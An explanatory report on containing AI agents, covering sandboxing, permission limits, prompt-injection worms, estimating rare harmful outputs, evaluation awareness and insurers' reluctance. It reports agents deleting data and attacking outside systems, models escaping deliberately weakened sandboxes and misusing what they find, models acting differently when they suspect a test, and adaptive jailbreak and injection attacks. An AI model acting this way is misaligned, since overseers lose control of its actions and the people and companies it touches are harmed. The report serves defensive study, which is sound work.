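In September 2026 a developer reported a similar accident with Claude Code. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but 614 folders among the copies were pointers to the original files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 working files it should have kept. The story rests on one developer's post, since removed, but the mistake is plausible. In a related warning, Anthropic tells anyone building a sandbox that the software must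 work out where a pointer leads before it checks whether the agent may go there.

A sandbox would have been very effective in this case, because "Don't change the originals" is a rule about files, and an operating system can enforce it by making those files read-only. The PocketOS rule against destructive commands is harder to enforce, because whether a deletion is destructive depends on what is deleted and whether another copy exists.

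Permissions that are safe for an employee may be too broad for an agent. Companies have long relied on employees to hesitate before doing something drastic, without writing this into their access rules. Docker, which sells sandboxes, discusses Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that tore down a production environment over a small bug. In Docker's view, a senior engineer with the same permissions would have paused and asked a colleague.

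Cowork's option to let an agent change files but not delete them gives only partial protection, because an agent can destroy a document just as thoroughly by replacing its contents. Backups protect against both deletion and overwriting. If the support shop copies its order database every hour to a place that the assistant's keys can't reach, it can lose at most an hour of orders to a deletion, though restoring the rest will take time. At PocketOS, the same token could delete both the database and the backups, so only Railway's separate copies limited the damage.

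### Instructions that travel between agents

Agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through a shared service. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) compares the danger to a computer worm, which spreads by copying itself from machine to machine.

An agent worm would need text that takes over any agent that reads it, and an agent that passes the text on. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points to the notes in OpenAI's package store, which changed the behavior of agents that read them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200 over one week in July. Green argues that a worm would have everything it needs if email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package store and people's personal assistants replaced the test agents.

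The comparison is weak in one respect, because OpenAI's agents were working on similar tasks and went looking for help, so they had a reason to follow the notes. Personal assistants have different owners and jobs, and an attacker's text would have to take them over against their owners' wishes. Green cites evidence published by OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating injections, but had not seen one in the wild by the end of September 2026. In March, Lemmer-Webber (2026) had predicted one in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. That forecast followed an attack in which a compromised software package installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 machines, but the agents had not spread the attack.

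After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows what determines whether a worm spreads. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the text to k new agents, and each of those obeys it with probability s. The average number of agents that each one hijacks is then

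R = k × s

and the outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and die out if it is below. Take k = 50. If s is 0.1%, R is 0.05 and the worm soon disappears. If s is 5%, R is 2.5, and a single hijacked agent leads on average to about 98 new ones in the fifth round.

These two values of s are close to Anthropic's benchmark results for one attempt and for 100 adaptive attempts. But the average success rate of many injections could badly understate the risk from one that someone has tested and refined. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so a text that takes over one assistant may take over most others running that model.

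In the formula, a cap on messages to new recipients reduces k, and training reduces s. Data tracking can bring s close to zero if no message from outside can trigger another message without a person's approval. A sandbox stops the spread only if it cuts the agent off from mail and shared documents, but most owners of a personal assistant want the assistant to use them.

### When a person is the channel

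Some LLM applications do harm without any tools when people believe their output. For example, a chatbot might give a voter the wrong registration deadline. Lampson's customer could recognise bad work from its results, but the voter may discover the mistake only after the deadline, having lost the chance to vote. Checking which sites the chatbot contacts would not prevent this. Ordinary code could recognise many questions about voting and answer with a link to the election office, which would be less helpful but much harder to get wrong.

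A false promise to a customer is easier to put right. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot told a bereaved customer to buy a ticket and claim a discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot was probably not an LLM application, since the conversation took place in November 2022, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked.

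If the support shop honours whatever the assistant promises, the shop bears the loss instead of the customer. It can then limit that loss, for example by having ordinary code insert the exact text of the returns policy whenever a customer asks about returns.

The harm also depends on whether the reader believes the output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered a false statement by ChatGPT that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the statement had not believed it and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Warnings are less likely to protect someone who has come to trust a chatbot over months.

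Other lawsuits concern much graver harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son harmful advice and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The alleged harm came from conversation alone, so limits on files, payments or network connections would not have affected it. The available measures are to train the model better, detect signs of distress, bring in a person, or restrict who may use the product.

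### Which measures address which harms

The table assumes that each measure works as intended. Its four columns don't cover backups or live monitoring, which would have limited the damage in several of these cases.

| Harm | Sandboxing | Authority limits | Data tracking | Model-layer defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files leave through an approved address | Only if the address comes off the list | Yes, if the check covers whose account receives the files | Yes, if it can follow data through the agent's own code | Make it less likely |
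| An agent cancels a stranger's booking | No | Yes, but the gym has to enforce them | No | Make it less likely |
| An agent attacks outsiders over an open connection | Yes, if the task can do without the connection | Only partly, because public sites let anyone open an account | Little, when the plan is the agent's own | Make it less likely |
| An agent deletes data it can change | Yes, for files that can be read-only | Yes, with keys that work only on the test system | No | Make it less likely, but instructions failed in both cases |
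| Agents pass on harmful instructions | Only by cutting off shared services | Slow the spread by capping messages | Yes, if outside text can't trigger actions | Slow the spread |
| A person believes a false or harmful statement | No | Only where fixed text can replace the model's answer | No | The main defence |

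## Can the chance of a harmful output be measured before release?

Better training and filters make harmful outputs less likely, but anyone who relies on them needs to know how unlikely. A measured rate would also replace the guesses in a rating method like OWASP's. Testing the application before release and counting the failures works for failures that are common in ordinary use, but much less well for rare failures, attacks, and situations the testers didn't think of.

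### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the shop runs its support assistant on 10,000 old emails and finds no wrong refund. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the shop still can't rule out 300 wrong refunds in a million emails. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need three million clean tests. Even then, the bound holds only if future emails resemble the old ones and the person checking the results notices every failure.

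Serious failures can be rarer than 10,000 tests would reveal. When Anthropic first reviewed its hacking tests, it found six runs in which a model had attacked real outside systems. It had looked at 141,006 runs, which McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describes as those where a model could conceivably have reached the internet. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance that 10,000 tests would all miss the behaviour is

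(1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

This rate of one in 23,500 runs doesn't apply to other uses. All six runs came from hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. A support assistant will probably never be in that situation, but a model that often is might attack far more frequently. The six runs also weren't independent, since four of them repeated the same exercise. A test suite without that exercise would have missed all four, however many times Anthropic ran it.

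### Forecasting a failure from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request in a pass-or-fail test may have one chance in a hundred of answering it next time, or one in a billion, and the test records a pass either way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. The paper calls the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. For one specific harmful answer, this can be calculated without waiting for the model to produce it, because the model assigns a probability to every token.

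The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect one.
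4. Extend the line to the number of queries the model will receive in use.

If the line is straight, then each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 5/6:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability among them | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
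| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·¹⁷, or about 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or about 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁸⁹, or about 1 in 780 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models of the time, using queries that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts are still useful to a developer whose tests would otherwise show no harmful outputs. But a forecast that is ten times too low could lead a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

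The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. Their forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the sample size.

Their shortcut of calculating the probability of one specific answer also misses all the other ways to word it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful answer with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, sample answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration:

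estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if a judge finds answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the altered copy. Suppose the original gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in ten, so each harmful answer counts for 0.001. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. A set of 500 samples from the original would usually contain no harmful answers.

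Angell and colleagues also showed that a single try can be misleading. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully under greedy decoding, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording mattered even more. For one request to Phi-4, a paraphrase with much the same meaning raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the next customer's wording, although estimates for many wordings together predicted the worst risk among new ones fairly well.

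The technique requires the model's weights, which the shop doesn't have because it rents its model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that works without the weights and estimates how often a model will use extreme amounts of computing. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts, so the shop would have to make its own estimate using its own mix of emails.

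*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training an agent so that a line fitted to a few tasks predicts its worst scores on many others. The training applies a correction only when it would also lower the risk on that task, because otherwise the agent could become more predictable by doing consistently worse.

### Replaying last month's conversations

Extrapolation is unnecessary when failures are common enough to count and the test inputs are realistic. OpenAI gets realistic inputs by reusing past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write it instead. They counted the bad replies and compared the rates with those after release. The shop could do the same with last year's emails and a dummy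 refund tool.

Most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by half or more between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. That assumption was closer for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

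Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and engineers can reduce those differences.

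Agents are harder to replay because their tools have real effects. For example, a replayed agent can't be allowed to issue a refund again, so another model has to simulate the payment service's response. OpenAI gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past tool results. When a third model was asked to tell the real continuation from the simulated one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

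Simulations can still be too small to reliably catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million has only about a one in ten chance of including. Their ChatGPT data also left out business customers and companies that connect to the model through their own software, so the forecasts don't cover a shop's AI assistant.

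### Attackers don't draw at random

All the calculations so far assume that inputs are random draws from a fixed source, but attackers choose their inputs and base each attempt on earlier ones. Once an attacker finds a wording that works, they can send it a thousand times or sell it to others. The shop then can't use its past failure rate to predict the rate for its next thousand emails.

Anthropic's prompt-injection figures for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. If the 100 attempts were independent, and each had a 0.1% chance, the second figure would be

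1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

It seems odd that attackers who learn should do worse than attackers who guess blindly. Rounding could explain it, since a true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1%. Another likely reason is that the targets differ. If a few scenarios are fairly easy to attack and the rest are nearly impossible, extra attempts mostly succeed where an earlier one would have succeeded anyway. Both explanations fit the published figures, but they lead to very different predictions for a more patient attacker:

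| Assumption | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario gives way 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Every scenario gives way 0.055% of the time | 0.055% | 5.4% | 42% |
| 8% of scenarios give way 1.25% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 5.7% | 8% |

None of the rows accounts for learning, which could push the real figure above all of them. Anthropic's result describes one group of attackers limited to 100 attempts. A shop can't use it as p in its risk calculation, because the shop doesn't know how many attempts its attackers will make or how skilled they will be.

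Researchers have underestimated how often attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of these defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

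Models have become harder to attack since then, but the newest results have the same weakness. Although none of the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded, by the 3/n rule the success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, four times the single-attempt figure for Opus 4.7. This bound applies only to attacks like those 720, so it doesn't cover attacks like the one Rehberger used against the same product, which he says works 80% of the time.

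### The situation nobody tested

Anthropic tests every model for misaligned behaviour before release, but acknowledges that these tests gave no warning of anything as severe as its 2026 incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution and with mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It now includes one in its standard tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

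Before release, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic trained without its tasks on respecting limits, did slightly worse on the alignment tests than a version trained with them. But the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the version without those tasks more usable, so Anthropic released it. A small real difference can't be distinguished from that variation without enough training runs.

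After the incidents, Anthropic recreated the conditions in two simulations. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside company's system. The other simulation gave a model ordinary coding jobs that it could finish only by getting past its sandbox.

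| Model | Severe action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in the coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking figures come from 150 runs, so the gap between 31% and 33% could easily be chance. The drop from Mythos 5's 82% is too large to be chance, and the successors clearly do better in this exercise. The two columns also rank the models differently, so neither is a general measure of how well a model respects limits.

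Mythos 5's 82% and the original review's one in 23,500 are rates of similar behaviour. They differ mostly because the situations were different. Anthropic built the simulation to bring the behaviour out, and used another model that tried to provoke it. Nobody knows how often a real task is impossible, ambiguous about permission and connected to the internet all at once, so nobody can convert the 82% into a rate for ordinary use.

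Even a real incident is a single sample of a model's behaviour, so it doesn't show how likely that behaviour was. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5% of runs.

### When the model knows it is a test

Another problem with the simulations is that a model may act differently when it thinks the situation isn't real. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs, it seemed to treat everything as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. These runs therefore can't show what it would do if it believed the whole situation was real. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the problem,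 because a model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

Models recognise most tests easily. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and tests, it labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

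A common worry is that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, reports a small experiment that fits this worry. Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated on the experiment's task, but adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative.

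OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a study of how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did, and the effect depended on whether the explanation was true. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between test and real behavior. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might continue despite a warning to show that it can finish the task.

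Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the model and what it takes the test to be about, so developers can't apply one correction to every result. They would at least need to publish the size of the error, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic does not. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its behavioural test transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without that awareness.

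Replaying a real transcript with one detail changed avoids some of this uncertainty. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that it believed was part of the exercise. In unchanged replays, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was years old, and so probably real, had little effect, with the rate at 67%. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This model therefore responded much more to limits on its permission than to evidence that the company was real. Anthropic couldn't have learned this from a count of failures, but the method requires an incident to replay.

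### Leaving the sandbox open on purpose

In November 2026 Anthropic published a test of what models do when their sandbox has a security weakness. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe giving models routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful just outside, such as a password or a file. Nothing in the prompt permits the model to leave. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, notes that a second, hardened sandbox surrounds each weakened one so that the test itself can't cause an incident.

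Anthropic's Siren test combines 26 sandboxes with different jobs and temptations to make more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of them, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic defines misuse as using what the model found there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The misuse rate was 0.6–1.6% for these models, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

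That is a large improvement, but the absolute figures depend heavily on the scenarios tested. Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts in Anthropic's earlier coding simulation, yet in Siren it went outside the sandbox and misused what it found about one time in eight. A company that had seen only the first result would have thought the model safe in this respect. Anthropic warns that Siren's rates are not probabilities for real use, where most sandboxes don't have a password left just outside them.

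Siren is better suited to comparing two ways of running the same model. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often models reached outside by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23–26 points in five of the six models. Models were 68–96% less likely to reach outside when the testers named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and report when the task needed something the model lacked.

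Anthropic combined those rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and with auto mode. Reaching outside fell to between 0% and 3.7%, and misuse fell to zero in five of the six models. By the 3/n rule, zero in 1,700 scenarios is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.18% in similar situations. The true bound is higher because the scenarios are combinations of 26 sandboxes, not independent tests. The six rules are still worth adding to any coding agent's instructions, since they take almost no effort to add and the comparison doesn't depend on how common such situations are.

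## What containment costs, and which applications should not be built

Most forms of containment limit an agent's usefulness more than a few extra rules in its prompt would, because they remove access that it could have used for its work. The support assistant has to look up orders to tell a customer where a kettle is, but that access also lets it reveal them.

A rough test is whether a permission earns more than it puts at risk. Suppose it is worth V a day to the shop, misuse would cost at most L, and the chance of that misuse on any day is p. The permission pays for itself if

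p × L < V, or p < V / L

Invented figures for two permissions give very different results:

| Permission | Worth per day (V) | Worst loss (L) | Break-even chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds up to the daily ceiling | £100 | £2,000 | 1 day in 20 |
| Read every customer's record | £20 | £2 million | 1 day in 100,000 |

If fraudsters used up the refund ceiling one day in 20, the shop would notice within a few months and could withdraw the permission. It can't learn in the same way whether the records are safe enough, because by the 3/n rule it would need 300,000 days without a leak, or more than 800 years. Much of the disagreement about which applications to build is about permissions like access to these records.

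### Asking a person each time

A company can keep a risky permission and have a person approve each use, but reviewing requests takes attention, which runs out. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and the figure was 97% in a later count. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. But the more prompts people see, the less carefully they read each one, a problem known as approval fatigue.

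Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. This takes less effort, but it works only if the user pays attention and understands what the agent is doing, and it gets harder when several agents run at once.

The sandbox that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% saves some of this attention. *Beyond permission prompts* bases that figure on Anthropic's internal usage, so other companies' savings may differ. Out of 100 prompts, 16 would remain. In the best case, the sandbox removes only prompts that users would have approved anyway, so the remaining 16 include all seven that they would have refused. Users would then have good reason to read each prompt, because they would refuse nearly half of them.

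Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

### What isolation costs

Starting a sandbox takes very little time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a commercial service, E2B, whose small Firecracker virtual machines start in under 200 milliseconds. For an agent that takes half a minute to answer, that adds less than 1% to the response time.

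Isolating the parts of an agent from each other can cost much more. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that gives each third-party app its own model session and memory. Apps can exchange data only through a central hub, which asks the user first. The researchers compared it with an otherwise similar system that had no isolation:

| Kind of request | Without isolation | With isolation | Extra time |
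|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |
| Several separate apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |

Both systems gave equally accurate answers when they used apps. Isolation added 30% or less to the time taken for about three-quarters of the requests. In a sample of the requests, it raised the cost by 85%.

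Almost all the extra time went into planning and retrieving stored information, because each isolated part had to work out its share of the task. Faster models would reduce this delay. The prototype ran on GPT-4 and started every app from scratch for each request. The researchers had the system grant every permission automatically, so the timings exclude the time a real user would spend deciding, which faster models won't reduce. The protection depends on those decisions. In tests with 1,598 attacks, a permission request appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, and a user who clicked through the warning would have let the attack proceed.

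Isolation also takes work to set up and maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody must configure it for each new capability. Anthropic moved Cowork's control loop out of its virtual machine because of startup failures. The local tool servers had also been harder to audit inside the machine, and updates to the machine broke them.

The virtual machine also keeps out companies' own security software, and logs collected afterwards don't replace live monitoring. This matters most to companies that must be able to inspect everything running on their computers. A program inside the virtual machine could monitor it live, but an agent that took over the machine could tamper with that program.

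Restricting data probably prevents more work than any other containment measure. In tests of FIDES, average task completion was 50%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

### How many agents run in a sandbox

These costs may help explain why many agents run without a sandbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documents on 30 widely used agents and found sandboxing or virtual machines described for nine. Of the 13 agents for business workflows, seven had optional guardrails but no documented containment. Some companies may use sandboxes without describing them, and a few may need them less. HubSpot's agents, for example, mostly work on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits what they can affect.

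Companies that use agents report a similar share. In a June 2026 survey of 107 organisations, VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* found that 30% isolated their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. The respondents chose to take part, so this is a rough guide. The share was 35% at mid-sized companies and 20% at larger ones, but the 20% represents only about seven companies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

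Coding agents vary widely in how they use sandboxing. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 systems as of July 2026, found that the most work on sandboxing had gone into OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code had a sandbox that users had to switch on, and Mistral Vibe had none. OpenCode relied on policy rules alone, even though it was one of the largest programs.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes a separate assessment of 100 agents. Whether an agent could execute tools explained 76% of the variation in blast radius, and sandboxing cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. Both numbers come from the assessors' scoring system, not from counts of real damage, so they partly reflect how the assessors chose to award points. A more concrete finding is that 38% of the agents could complete irreversible actions before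 any monitoring was likely to react.

### Official advice to do without

Some security officials conclude that certain applications shouldn't use an LLM at all. David C argues that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, one that is still there after a company has taken its chosen precautions. If a system's security can't tolerate that risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He fears a repeat of database injection, when companies put vulnerable websites online and then spent a decade dealing with the breaches.

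In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK went further. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since using simpler automation or dropping the task may carry less risk.

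One of their scenarios closely resembles the shop. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds a third-party scheduling tool that has broad access, without properly reviewing it. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. None of this requires the model to misbehave, so better training alone would not have prevented the attack.

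The advice is less absolute than "only low-risk tasks" sounds, because the same agencies also describe how to handle high-impact actions. A human should approve them beforehand, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent could therefore prepare a large payment for somebody to authorise. But much of the safety then depends on that person's attention, and in Anthropic's trial paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

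### A risk that insurers would rather not price

A company can often insure against a risk it can't remove, but many insurers are trying to avoid the risks of LLM applications. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Mosaic Insurance considers LLM outputs too unpredictable for traditional underwriting and calls them "a black box". Mosaic does sell specialist cover for software with AI features. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims related to generative AI would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

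Insurers lack past claims to base prices on. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* adds that it is unclear whether general liability or cyber cover should pay if, say, an AI program injures somebody.

They also worry that many customers will have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance per year of a £100,000 claim. The average total is £1 million a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay between about £400,000 and £1.6 million in 19 years out of 20, and can set its premiums to cover that. If every shop uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £100 million in the other. The average is still £1 million a year, but an insurer that based its premiums on it could go bankrupt. Real shops would fall somewhere between these extremes. Staufer and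 colleagues found that almost all the agents they examined relied on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

By July 2026, ways to exclude AI from insurance cover were widely available in the United States. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses from Verisk, which writes policy wording for insurers. The clauses remove cover for various injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer WR Berkley has a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors. LaPorte's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies.

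Approval doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion, and Joe Lam, Verisk's vice president for liability, didn't know how many insurers were adopting its clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead. Lam argues that exclusions keep the market working, because underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

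An insurer's refusal is weak evidence that a particular application is dangerous. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to a shop that uses AI to tidy its product descriptions as well as one that lets an agent handle payments. But the refusal does affect what the second shop can afford. Wrong refunds are the shop's own loss, which a liability policy would not normally cover, and the refund ceiling keeps them small. The ceiling does not limit claims from customers whose records leaked, and without insurance the shop would have to pay those itself. The law firm Fenwick warns that as insurers narrow each type of policy separately, a company may have no policy that fully covers an AI failure.

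### A model held back

In April 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a whole model. It judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for general release and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, forgoing sales of its most capable product. This is a less direct precedent for the shop because the main concern was the model's hacking ability, which an attacker could use even if the sandbox worked.

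The decision was also meant to be temporary. Anthropic expected wider release of models with similar abilities to become appropriate as defenders strengthened important systems and safeguards improved. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An application that is too risky this year may be acceptable next year, but only if somebody has fixed the systems it could damage.

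### The cost of doing without

Anthropic's engineers argue that as agents take on work that used to need a person or a team, the drawbacks of not using them grow, which strongly favours adoption "as long as products can be made safe". Anthropic sells agents, and whether they can be made safe is the point in dispute. But going without agents does have drawbacks, since a shop that answers every email by hand may keep customers waiting for days, and some of them will have urgent problems.

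That loss is only the difference between the agent and the next best option. An ordinary tracking page can tell customers where their kettle is without a model reading anything. V in the shop's test should therefore be what the agent adds beyond such a page, which is not much for many permissions.

Employees may also use an agent that their company has refused to approve. Eugene Neelou, who leads the assessment of 100 agents, told Help Net Security that coding and computer-use agents are often self-serve products that employees adopt without going through procurement. These agents had the weakest defences of all the types assessed. A company that bans agents without offering a sandboxed alternative could still be exposed to their risks and have no controls in place.

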